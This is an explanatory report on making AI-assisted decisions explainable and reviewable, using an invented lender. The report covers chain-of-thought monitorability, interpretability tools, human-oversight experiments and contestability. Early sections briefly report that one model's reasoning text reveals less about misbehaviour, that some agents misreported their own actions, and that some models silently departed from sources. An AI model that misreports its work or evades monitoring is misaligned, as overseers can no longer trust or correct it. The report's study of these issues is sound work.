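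An organisation that relies on a model's reasoning text depends on something that developers may change. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that people could generally learn a good deal about leading models' behaviour from their reasoning text, and usually more when it was longer. But OpenAI's document on its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning text reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

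Part of OpenAI's Astra model repeats internal calculations without writing the results down. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that some safety researchers feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable.

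In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more without writing down their reasoning. Some kinds of training also make it easier to control what appears in a chain of thought. The measures of both effects are imperfect, but the researchers expect reasoning text to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. A lender that switches to a better model may therefore get a worse record of the model's reasoning, and should repeat its tests after every change of model.

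For agents, an organisation also needs to check written accounts against the logs, because some recent agents have misreported their own actions.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network through its internal calculations. In principle, it could avoid the problem of unreliable accounts, because these calculations produce the answer.

At each stage of processing, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers and each number helps represent many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which in this field are patterns across many numbers that correspond to concepts such as "late payment" or "the text is in French", rather than items of input such as income.

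A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds these patterns. Researchers train it to rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. "Sparse" means almost all the f values must be zero.

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers to represent three concepts:

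- low income: (1, 0)
- heavy debts: (0, 1)
- missed payment: (0.6, 0.8)

If the numbers are (1.2, 1.6), they could mean 1.2 of low income plus 1.6 of heavy debts, or 2 of missed payment. The autoencoder selects the second reading because it needs one pattern instead of two. This is usually a good guess when few concepts are present at once, but it would be wrong about an applicant with low income and heavy debts who had never missed a payment. People also have to work out what each pattern means, mostly by reading the texts in which it is strong.

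Features show which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. Researchers try to show this for a single prompt by building an attribution graph. They replace parts of the model with a more readable version built from features, draw an arrow wherever one feature contributes to another or to the answer, and remove the weak connections. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes these graphs as hypotheses. To test one, the researchers suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

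#### How Claude added 36 and 59

In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, calculates 36 + 59. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

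When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The answer was right and the explanation described a valid method, but the graph showed that Claude had used a different one. It had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and had separately learned a way to do it. A model's explanation of why a loan was refused could be wrong in the same way, since its training text includes many explanations of why lenders refuse people.

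#### What a graph leaves out

Addition problems are short and have one right answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs of a model's calculations gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only part of the calculation. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file with payslips and bank statements can easily run to several thousand.

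The first graphs also did not explain attention, a central mechanism in language models that determines which earlier words the model uses at each point. A graph could have shown that "missed payment" contributed to "refuse", but not why the model used that line of the file instead of the next one, in which the bank admitted an error. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread described a way to add attention to the graphs, but noted that many questions about it remained open.

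Circuit tracing also requires access to a model's internal numbers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights, but a bank that uses a closed model over the internet can't apply it.

Some methods published in 2026 need less labour. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) introduces VERITAS, a program that translates a model's internal states into words and tracks how they develop as the model writes its reasoning. It flags reasoning that doesn't seem to match those states and gives readable reasons for each flag. It beat the existing detectors on two benchmarks with two models. The paper recommends using VERITAS's output for diagnosis and not as a true account of what the model did.

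*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested the hiring decisions of 29 models across 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The study traced these biases partly to alignment training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. This training had shifted the models' internal representation of disability so that it was more strongly associated with lower chances of being hired. An employer could use this finding to reject a model or demand changes, but it wouldn't tell a disabled candidate whether they had been denied an interview because of their disability.

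There appears to be no published case of an organisation using an attribution graph or a similar tool to explain a decision to the person affected. For now, these methods are more useful to developers and auditors, who can spend days on one suspicious pattern.

### Making the system easier to check

A deployer has much more control over the system around a language model than over the model itself. The deployer can require evidence for each answer, divide the work into smaller steps, or leave the decision to a fixed rule.

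#### Tying answers to passages

The lender could require its model to quote the paragraph of the credit policy that supports each refusal. Software can check that the quotation appears in the policy, which catches invented rules, and an employee can judge whether it supports the decision. These checks don't show that the model refused the loan because of that paragraph, since it may have produced the same decision without it.

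A model may also depart from a source it has been told to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stay faithful to sources containing material they were inclined to reject. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an answer that didn't follow it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without any sign in its reasoning that it was doing so, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81% of cases. Overriding a source may be sensible when the source is dangerous, but an official who asks for a summary of a claimant's statement needs to know what the claimant wrote, including the parts the model would treat as implausible.

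#### Splitting a decision into steps

The lender can ask the model separately what the applicant earns, what they owe and when they last missed a payment, instead of asking whether to approve the loan. Young cites work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which breaking questions into smaller ones made the model's reasoning more faithful. An employee can also check each small answer more easily than one long argument.

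Lyu and colleagues developed a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and an ordinary computer runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of the second step, because nothing else produces the answer. The model can still mistranslate the question, and the method doesn't work for questions that nobody can express as a program, such as whether an applicant seems sincere.

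#### Letting a fixed rule decide

The lender's formula is already such a program, so the language model only has to supply its inputs. For the refused applicant, it would fill in a form with three entries and quote the source of each:

| Fact | Value | Where the model found it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 30,000 euros | Payslip: "monthly pay 2,500"; contract: "12 payments a year" | Multiply 2,500 by 12 |
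| Total debts | 18,000 euros | Credit agency report: "total outstanding 18,000" | Compare with the report |
| Last missed payment | 10 November 2025 | Credit agency report: "10.11.2025, unpaid" | Compare with the report, or ask the applicant |

Ordinary software then checks three conditions and calculates the score. Income is below 35,000 euros, debts are 60% of income, and the missed payment is less than a year old on 3 March 2026. All three hold, so the score is 40, as before, and the lender refuses the loan.

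The refusal letter can list the three entries. If the payment was actually missed in November 2024, the applicant will see the wrong date and can object to it. With the correct date, the score is 60, which means approval. If the language model had made the whole decision, the same misreading might have appeared as a phrase such as "recent payment difficulties", and the applicant would have had no date to dispute.

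The design also limits the influence of irrelevant facts. The formula doesn't use religion, gender or tone, so these can affect the decision only by changing one of the three entries. The lender can test for this by changing the name on 1,000 old applications and comparing the resulting forms with the originals. The decisions will be the same if none of the entries change.

The model's reading errors still add up. If it reads each entry correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, of cases. With 10,000 applications a year, around 300 would contain at least one wrong entry. Many of these errors wouldn't change the outcome. The lender can measure the error rate by having staff check a sample.

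The lender can easily undo these advantages. If it adds an entry called "stable employment: yes or no" without defining it, the language model is making part of the decision again. A language model should also not write the refusal letter freely, because it may add reasons the formula never used. A template filled from the form avoids this.

A fixed rule also ignores everything that isn't on the form. For example, the applicant may have attached a letter from the bank admitting that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. The lender could add a field for disputed facts and send those cases to an employee, but somebody has to think of such fields in advance.

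The approach suits loans because the relevant facts are mostly numbers and dates. An employer can't reduce a cover letter in this way, but can ask the model narrower questions, such as whether the letter describes managing a budget, and require it to quote the sentence that shows this. Someone still has to decide whether the experience is enough for the job.

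## Does human review make decisions better and easier to explain?

Organisations often respond to doubts about automated decisions by having a person check the decisions. At the invented lender, an employee saw the score of 40 and confirmed the refusal after 50 seconds. Whether this check improved the decision depends on the employee's task, what they could see, and how good people are at catching a machine's mistakes. Experiments mostly suggest that people are not good at catching them.

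### Approving, monitoring and governing

Writers on the subject distinguish three roles, which can all exist in the same organisation.

| Role | Usual name | Example at the lender | What this person could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each decision before it takes effect | Human in the loop | An employee reads every file before the letter goes out | Why they confirmed or changed this refusal |
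| Monitors the system and can intervene | Human on the loop | A team leader watches the refusal rate and can reverse decisions | Why refusals rose in March, and what the lender did about it |
| Governs whether and how the organisation uses the system | Human in command | A manager rules out using the model for self-employed applicants | Why the lender uses a model for this kind of loan at all |

A second guide from the Spanish agency AESIA (2025) usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems. It advises against relying on someone who steps in only after the system has acted, because the harm may be hard to undo. It also acknowledges that there are often too many decisions for a person to check each one.

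A fourth option, which needs no constant attention, is to build limits into a system so that it hands certain decisions to a person. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes a 2020 European Commission paper that suggested this approach. The lender's software could pass to a person every application that contains a disputed payment.

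### What the law expects of a reviewer

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following:

| What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean at the lender |
|---|---|
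| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that the model can't tell a disputed payment from a missed one |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that "40, refuse" will make the refusal seem right |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 60 is the threshold, and that heavy debts and a missed payment count more together |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approve the loan despite the score |
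| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt all refusals if the credit agency's data looks wrong |

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

Article 14 will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. It mainly addresses providers, but Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

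Colorado's new act is more specific about the review itself. The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and who also:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it.

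From January 2027, people can request such a review after an adverse decision, but deployers must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state attorney general's rules may clarify what that means.

The employee who confirmed the invented refusal would fail this test because they saw the score but no payslips, and so did not consider the primary evidence. It is much harder to tell whether a reviewer "defaults" to the output. Someone who agrees with the system in 99% of cases may be deferring to it, or the system may be right 99% of the time.

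### Organising oversight step by step

The 2026 framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a loop that the people responsible repeat for as long as the system is in use. Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with an AI system that analyses recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. In their example, poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their ratings.

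1. Monitor the system. The hiring manager has a tool that warns of poor sound and transcription errors, and a technician compares ratings across groups.
2. Assess the risk. They consider whether the rating is a fair basis for judging this applicant, or this group.
3. Decide whether to intervene, using their training and any rules the employer has set.
4. Intervene. The hiring manager can ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently. The technician or a compliance officer can stop the system.

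Human review can fail at several points. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical way to intervene. At the lender, review failed at the first step because the employee had no payslips to look at.

An organisation using the framework first chooses which levels of oversight matter to it, from checks on single cases to legal compliance, and works out which of them it is responsible for. For each level, it then describes the task, technology, people and organisation, and how they will carry out the four steps.

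Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. For hiring, writing down everyone's role revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers filled in the forms themselves, so the exercise shows that the method can uncover gaps in a plan, but not that it prevents harm.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

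Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. Values around 0.2 count as small and values around 0.5 as medium.

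| What the researchers compared | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

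A bank whose loan officers start using a model will probably make better decisions than before. But if the model is more accurate than the officers, having them check its decisions will probably make those decisions worse.

Two experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

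A conscientious reviewer can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and the reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 mistakes but overturns 6 of the 90 correct decisions. The lender now gets 88 right. The four people with corrected decisions have good reason to be grateful, and the lender could cite them as proof that review works.

The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because results varied widely between experiments. The analysis also leaves out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, and benefits that the experiments did not measure. A loan officer who can phone the bank about a disputed payment can get information the model lacks, so the officer's help might be much more valuable than it would be in a laboratory.

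### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Showing reviewers why a model reached its output may not stop them from overriding the wrong decisions. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, neither explanations nor figures for the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues looked at earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help, including one on loan defaults. They found that the AI was so much better than the people that it would have done better alone. For their own study, they chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, to give people a real chance to contribute. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test.

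On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation, which used LIME to highlight the most influential words, reached 88%, not a significant difference. The other tasks followed the same pattern, with no significant benefit from explanations.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, highlighting the reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanations made the answer more persuasive without helping people judge it. On the book reviews, people did slightly better with explanations when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easier to spot.

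These were post-hoc explanations or, for the logic questions, arguments written by a person. An interpretable model might do better, since people can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference had to come from how the model was presented.

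People who could see the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow its good predictions. People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see this figure stayed closer to the prediction than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices at a tenth of the New York level.

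The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they added a note to some people's screens saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. This suggests that telling the lender's reviewer "the stated income doesn't match the payslips" would be more useful than showing them the complete formula.

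Both studies tested online workers, and a trained loan officer may be better at noticing what is odd about a case. But Gaube and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the damage done by wrong AI advice.

All these experiments used systems that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their exact figures may not apply to current models, but there is little reason to expect reviewing to be easier now. As models become more accurate than the people who check them, more workplaces will resemble the experiments in which review lowered accuracy. A language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong decision, which is likely to persuade a reviewer more than a few highlighted words would.

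### Reviewing a biased system

Even if human reviewers make a system slightly less accurate, they might still be worth having if they prevent discrimination. To test whether they do, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

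The applicants were 528 members of the public. Adding up numbers against the clock stood in for doing a job, and a game in which they received money and chose how much to repay stood in for a loan. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

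Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some had no AI, some had the fair model and some had the generic model. Those with AI also saw how each characteristic had affected the model's assessment. The researchers told everyone who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

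The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. German professionals tended to favour German applicants and Italians tended to favour Italians, and some adjusted the fair model's advice to match these preferences. An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the study, said that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice.

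In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people took part in this stage, and choosing between short profiles for a few euros is much simpler than deciding on a real loan. Even so, the reviewers in the experiment had several advantages that real ones often lack, including a plain warning, a visible explanation and complete freedom to disagree, and these were not enough.

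### Does a reviewer make a flawed system look safe?

In his 2022 article *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green concluded from evidence of this kind that requiring people to correct an algorithm gives false reassurance if they can't do so reliably. Such a rule can legitimise a system that an agency should never have adopted, because officials can answer every objection by saying that a person has the final word.

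The rule can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Suppose an applicant discovers that the lender calculated their income from 12 salaries instead of 13. The lender could say that an employee checked the case and should have noticed the error. But the employee didn't write the software, set the workload or decide to leave payslips off the screen. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, and cite Madeleine Elish's work on how individual overseers become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

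*Keeping an Eye on AI* argues that bad oversight is a reason to design better oversight. It treats the reviewer as one part of a larger arrangement, in which other people watch for patterns that nobody could see in a single case. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the Joint Research Centre's experiment. It recommends fairer systems, guidance on when to override them and continuous monitoring of the results, instead of relying on individual reviewers' judgement.

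The apartment experiments support this reply to some extent, since a short note about an unusual case was enough to remove one disadvantage. But they don't resolve Green's objection about legitimacy. A lender that adopts a well-designed review process still has to find out whether it works, and until then the reviewer's presence is no reason to trust the system. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. An organisation that takes the reply seriously should be able to accept that condition.

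### Making review work

#### Seventy-two seconds per case

A reviewer who has 400 cases in an eight-hour day can spend 72 seconds on each without breaks, or 63 seconds if lunch and meetings take up an hour of the day. In that time, the reviewer would have to open the file, compare the payslips with the stated income, check the debts against the credit report, reach a conclusion and write down a reason.

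Participants in experiments by Bansal and colleagues took about 17 seconds to judge a short beer or book review, and about a minute to answer one logic question. If properly checking a loan file takes ten minutes, one reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour day, and a lender would need nine reviewers to check 400 files a day.

Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the workload, so their experiments don't show where the lender should set its caseload limit. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and that people find it hard to stay alert during long periods of passive monitoring. A limit makes a real check possible but doesn't ensure one happens. The lender could time a few careful reviews, base the limit on those times, and stop describing anything faster as a review.

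#### Choosing which cases to review

The lender could instead give the reviewer only 40 of the 400 cases, which would leave 12 minutes for each. This works only if most of the mistakes are among those 40.

A model's confidence can help reviewers find its mistakes. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AI got 8 of the 50 beer reviews wrong, and a reviewer who checked only the 25 it was least confident about would have seen 7 of those 8 mistakes. The figures for the book reviews were the same.

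The researchers also showed people arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The lender's formula has no measure of confidence, and the distance from the threshold would be a poor substitute. The applicant with 13 salaries scored 40 and should have scored 75, so a reviewer who looked only at scores near the threshold of 60 would have missed the mistake. But a small correction to the income was enough to change the outcome, because the stated income was just under 35,000 euros and the debts were just over 40% of it. It would be better to review cases where a small correction to the input would change the outcome, cases with missing or conflicting documents, and a random sample to catch mistakes nobody anticipated.

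In the EU, if nobody looks at the other 360 cases, any refusals among them are decisions made by a computer alone, so the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR apply.

An organisation can also divide each case, leaving the arithmetic to the software and the disputed facts to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than either people or AI alone, but with so few results this could easily be due to chance.

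#### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees "40, refuse" first may look for reasons to agree. The lender could hide the score until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide some evidence that making a judgement before seeing a model's prediction may help people correct its mistakes. In their third experiment, people estimated apartment prices before they knew a model would be involved, and could revise their estimates later. Those who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than similar people in the first two experiments. The researchers think that making an estimate first may have helped people notice unusual apartments. But they did not randomly assign people to judge before or after seeing the model, and the third experiment also differed in other ways, such as having a shorter training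 phase.

Some software already requires reviewers to finish their own assessment before they see the AI's. *DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes one such tool, for evaluating documents such as grant applications. Once reviewers finish, the tool shows them both assessments side by side, with the evidence for each AI rating. The paper demonstrates the tool on one research article but doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions.

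Judging first takes longer than 72 seconds per case allows, but it gives reviewers regular practice in making decisions themselves. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, and cite a 2025 study that raised this concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies.

#### Planted mistakes

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by deliberately showing them wrong outputs. AESIA calls this a "forced error" mode. In one of its examples, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct it.

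The guide recommends using this mode only in training and test environments, because a mistake planted in live operation could lead to a real one. This makes the test safer but also easier, since reviewers who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than they would in their normal work.

Suppose the lender plants 20 mistakes among 200 old applications and a reviewer catches 12. The lender learns that around 40% of such mistakes may get through even under good conditions. It should also count the correct decisions the reviewer overturned, because someone who rejects everything the system proposes would catch all 20 mistakes. AESIA also recommends the exercise as training, but offers no evidence that it makes people better reviewers.

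#### Tracking overrides

The override rate is the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. It is simple to calculate but easy to misread. If a reviewer changes 2 of 400 decisions, the model may be excellent or the reviewer may not be reading the files. The planted mistakes can help distinguish these cases. A reviewer who rarely overrides the system but caught 18 of 20 planted mistakes is probably doing the job well.

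The lender can also check what happened after each override. If reviewers approved 100 loans that the model would have refused, the lender will eventually learn how many of those borrowers repaid. It cannot learn this about applicants whose refusals the reviewers confirmed, because they received no loan.

The Joint Research Centre's results are a reason to break the figures down by group. If reviewers overturn 8% of refusals for Germans and 4% for Italians with similar finances, the review itself may be discriminatory. EU Policy Lab sensibly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, although the experiment did not test this.

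### What a reviewer adds to an explanation, and what they take away

A good reviewer can answer questions that can't be answered from a formula. If the applicant sent a letter from their bank admitting that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, the reviewer can say whether they read and believed it, and why it did or didn't change the outcome. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A reviewer can also explain how the score relates to the lender's policy, which is closer to the justification many applicants want than a list of points.

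But human review adds a second decision process, usually a less transparent one than the first. Suppose two applicants both have heavy debts and a recent missed payment, so both score 50. The reviewer approves one and refuses the other. The lender can fully explain the scores from the formula, but may be unable to explain the different outcomes unless the reviewer wrote down a reason.

Review also makes counterfactual explanations less certain. With the formula alone, the lender can say for certain that the refused applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. If reviewers sometimes reject people with 60 points, the lender can say only that approval would have been likely. It can rerun the formula on an altered application, but a reviewer can't forget the original case and decide again.

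People can also give unfaithful accounts of their own decisions. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature model whose weights they could see than in the eight-feature black box, yet they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence was small and did not reappear in the second experiment. The professionals who admitted in interviews that they put company interests before fairness are a more worrying example, because a reviewer is unlikely to give that reason in a refusal letter.

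The lender can reduce these problems by having reviewers record their reasons when they decide and name the document they relied on, whether they confirm or overturn a refusal. A note such as "Debts checked against credit report of 3 March; no evidence of a dispute" is short, and someone else can verify it. If the note says only "Agree with score", the reviewer has added nothing to the explanation, and the letter to the applicant should explain the formula and not present the reviewer's confirmation as a second opinion.

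## Do explanations let people overturn wrong decisions?

Someone who is refused a loan can seek recourse, by changing their circumstances and applying again, or contest the refusal. Recourse assumes that the lender judged them correctly, whereas contesting allows that the lender may have made a mistake. The two require different information, and most methods for explaining models were developed for recourse.

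### Someone else's missed payment

Suppose the missed payment in the invented applicant's file belongs to a stranger with the same name. The applicant has a low income and heavy debts but has always paid on time. Their correct score is 60, so the lender should have approved the loan.

Advice about recourse would be harmful here. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it would approve the loan if they repaid 6,000 of their 18,000 euros of debt. An applicant who did so would be making up for a stranger's late payment. The wrong entry would stay in the credit agency's file, where the next lender would find it.

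Whether the applicant discovers the mistake depends on which explanation they receive. All of these accurately describe how the lender's model treated the file:

| What the lender tells the applicant | Could it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|
| "We would approve the loan if you repaid 6,000 euros of debt" | No |
| Debts −25, income −10, missed payment 0 | No |
| Debts −17.5, missed payment −12.5, income −10 | Yes, if the applicant realises that the lender has a missed payment on file |
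| "Heavy debts and a missed payment together led to the refusal" | Yes |
| "The credit agency reported a payment due on 10 November 2025 as unpaid" | Yes, and the applicant knows whom to contact |

In the second row, the reference applicant has also missed a payment, so the missed payment gets zero weight. An applicant who received only this attribution would have no reason to ask about their payment history.

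### Errors that concern somebody else

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even an explanation that reveals a model is behaving oddly is rarely enough to overturn a decision. They trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the tree is probably wrong about one of the two amounts. But the mistake could be approving the larger loan, in which case the applicant has no grounds for complaint.

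In one of their artificial examples, a lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles the true chance for people below that level. Someone with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is rightly refused. Someone with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and is wrongly approved. The first person would learn from a counterfactual explanation that a slightly better application would have succeeded. This is true and points to a real error, but the error is the second person's approval.

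Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and anchors. In each case, they assume that the applicant's common sense is correct, which is generous because it often isn't. For example, a lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old very differently for good legal reasons, although they are almost the same age.

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals by considering different kinds of mistake. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her the highest ratio it would have accepted, she can calculate that hers is lower. But the bank could instead give her another true counterfactual that would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote think it would be easier and more reliable to show applicants their data and ask whether it is correct.

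Discrimination is harder to expose. Advice about recourse has to concern things people can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A single counterfactual may also miss it. An employer's model might still reject a woman from an ethnic minority if only her sex or only her ethnicity were different, but accept her if both were. Two such characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. An organisation that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) is about situations like this, where the two sides have opposing interests.

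Huang and Grote distinguish between information that justifies reviewing a decision and information that justifies reversing it. This settles part of the dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues are right that an absurd counterfactual doesn't prove that a particular refusal was wrong, but it is a good reason for someone to review the file.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to change its decision by its own standards.

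The simplest way to challenge a decision is to prove that the data was wrong. If the applicant shows that the missed payment isn't theirs, the lender can rerun its formula and get 60. It could then defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

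The second kind is a relevant fact that the model never considered. Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but only because they were in hospital, and they had enough money in their account. The score of 40 is correct for the three facts in the formula, but the lender now knows more. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender uses it as well as possible. Real lenders may not, since a persuasive story can mislead a loan officer. The applicant also has to persuade someone that the hospital stay matters, because the formula doesn't include it.

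The third comes from the Rashomon effect, in which many models are about equally accurate. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models are wrong about this person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this and think people should be told how much the models disagree about them.

The disagreement shows that the outcome depended on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used in training. It doesn't mean that this refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if the applicant really would fail to repay, the refusal is correct and the 30 approvals are the mistakes. The disagreement is a strong reason to review the refusal, but a weaker reason to reverse it than proof of a wrong entry would be.

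### Five ways a challenge can fail

Even someone with good evidence needs a person who will consider it and can change the outcome. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five points at which a challenge can fail. The examples here apply these points to the invented lender.

| Failure | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The refusal letter gives no reason | An explanation |
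| Explanation without evidence | The letter mentions a missed payment, but the applicant can't see the entry or test its effect | Access to the data and the system |
| Evidence without a forum | The applicant can prove that the payment isn't theirs, but nobody handles complaints | An appeal procedure |
| A forum without standards | An employee hears the complaint and can reject it for any reason | Published criteria |
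| Standards without remedies | The lender admits the mistake but doesn't change the decision | A duty to correct it |

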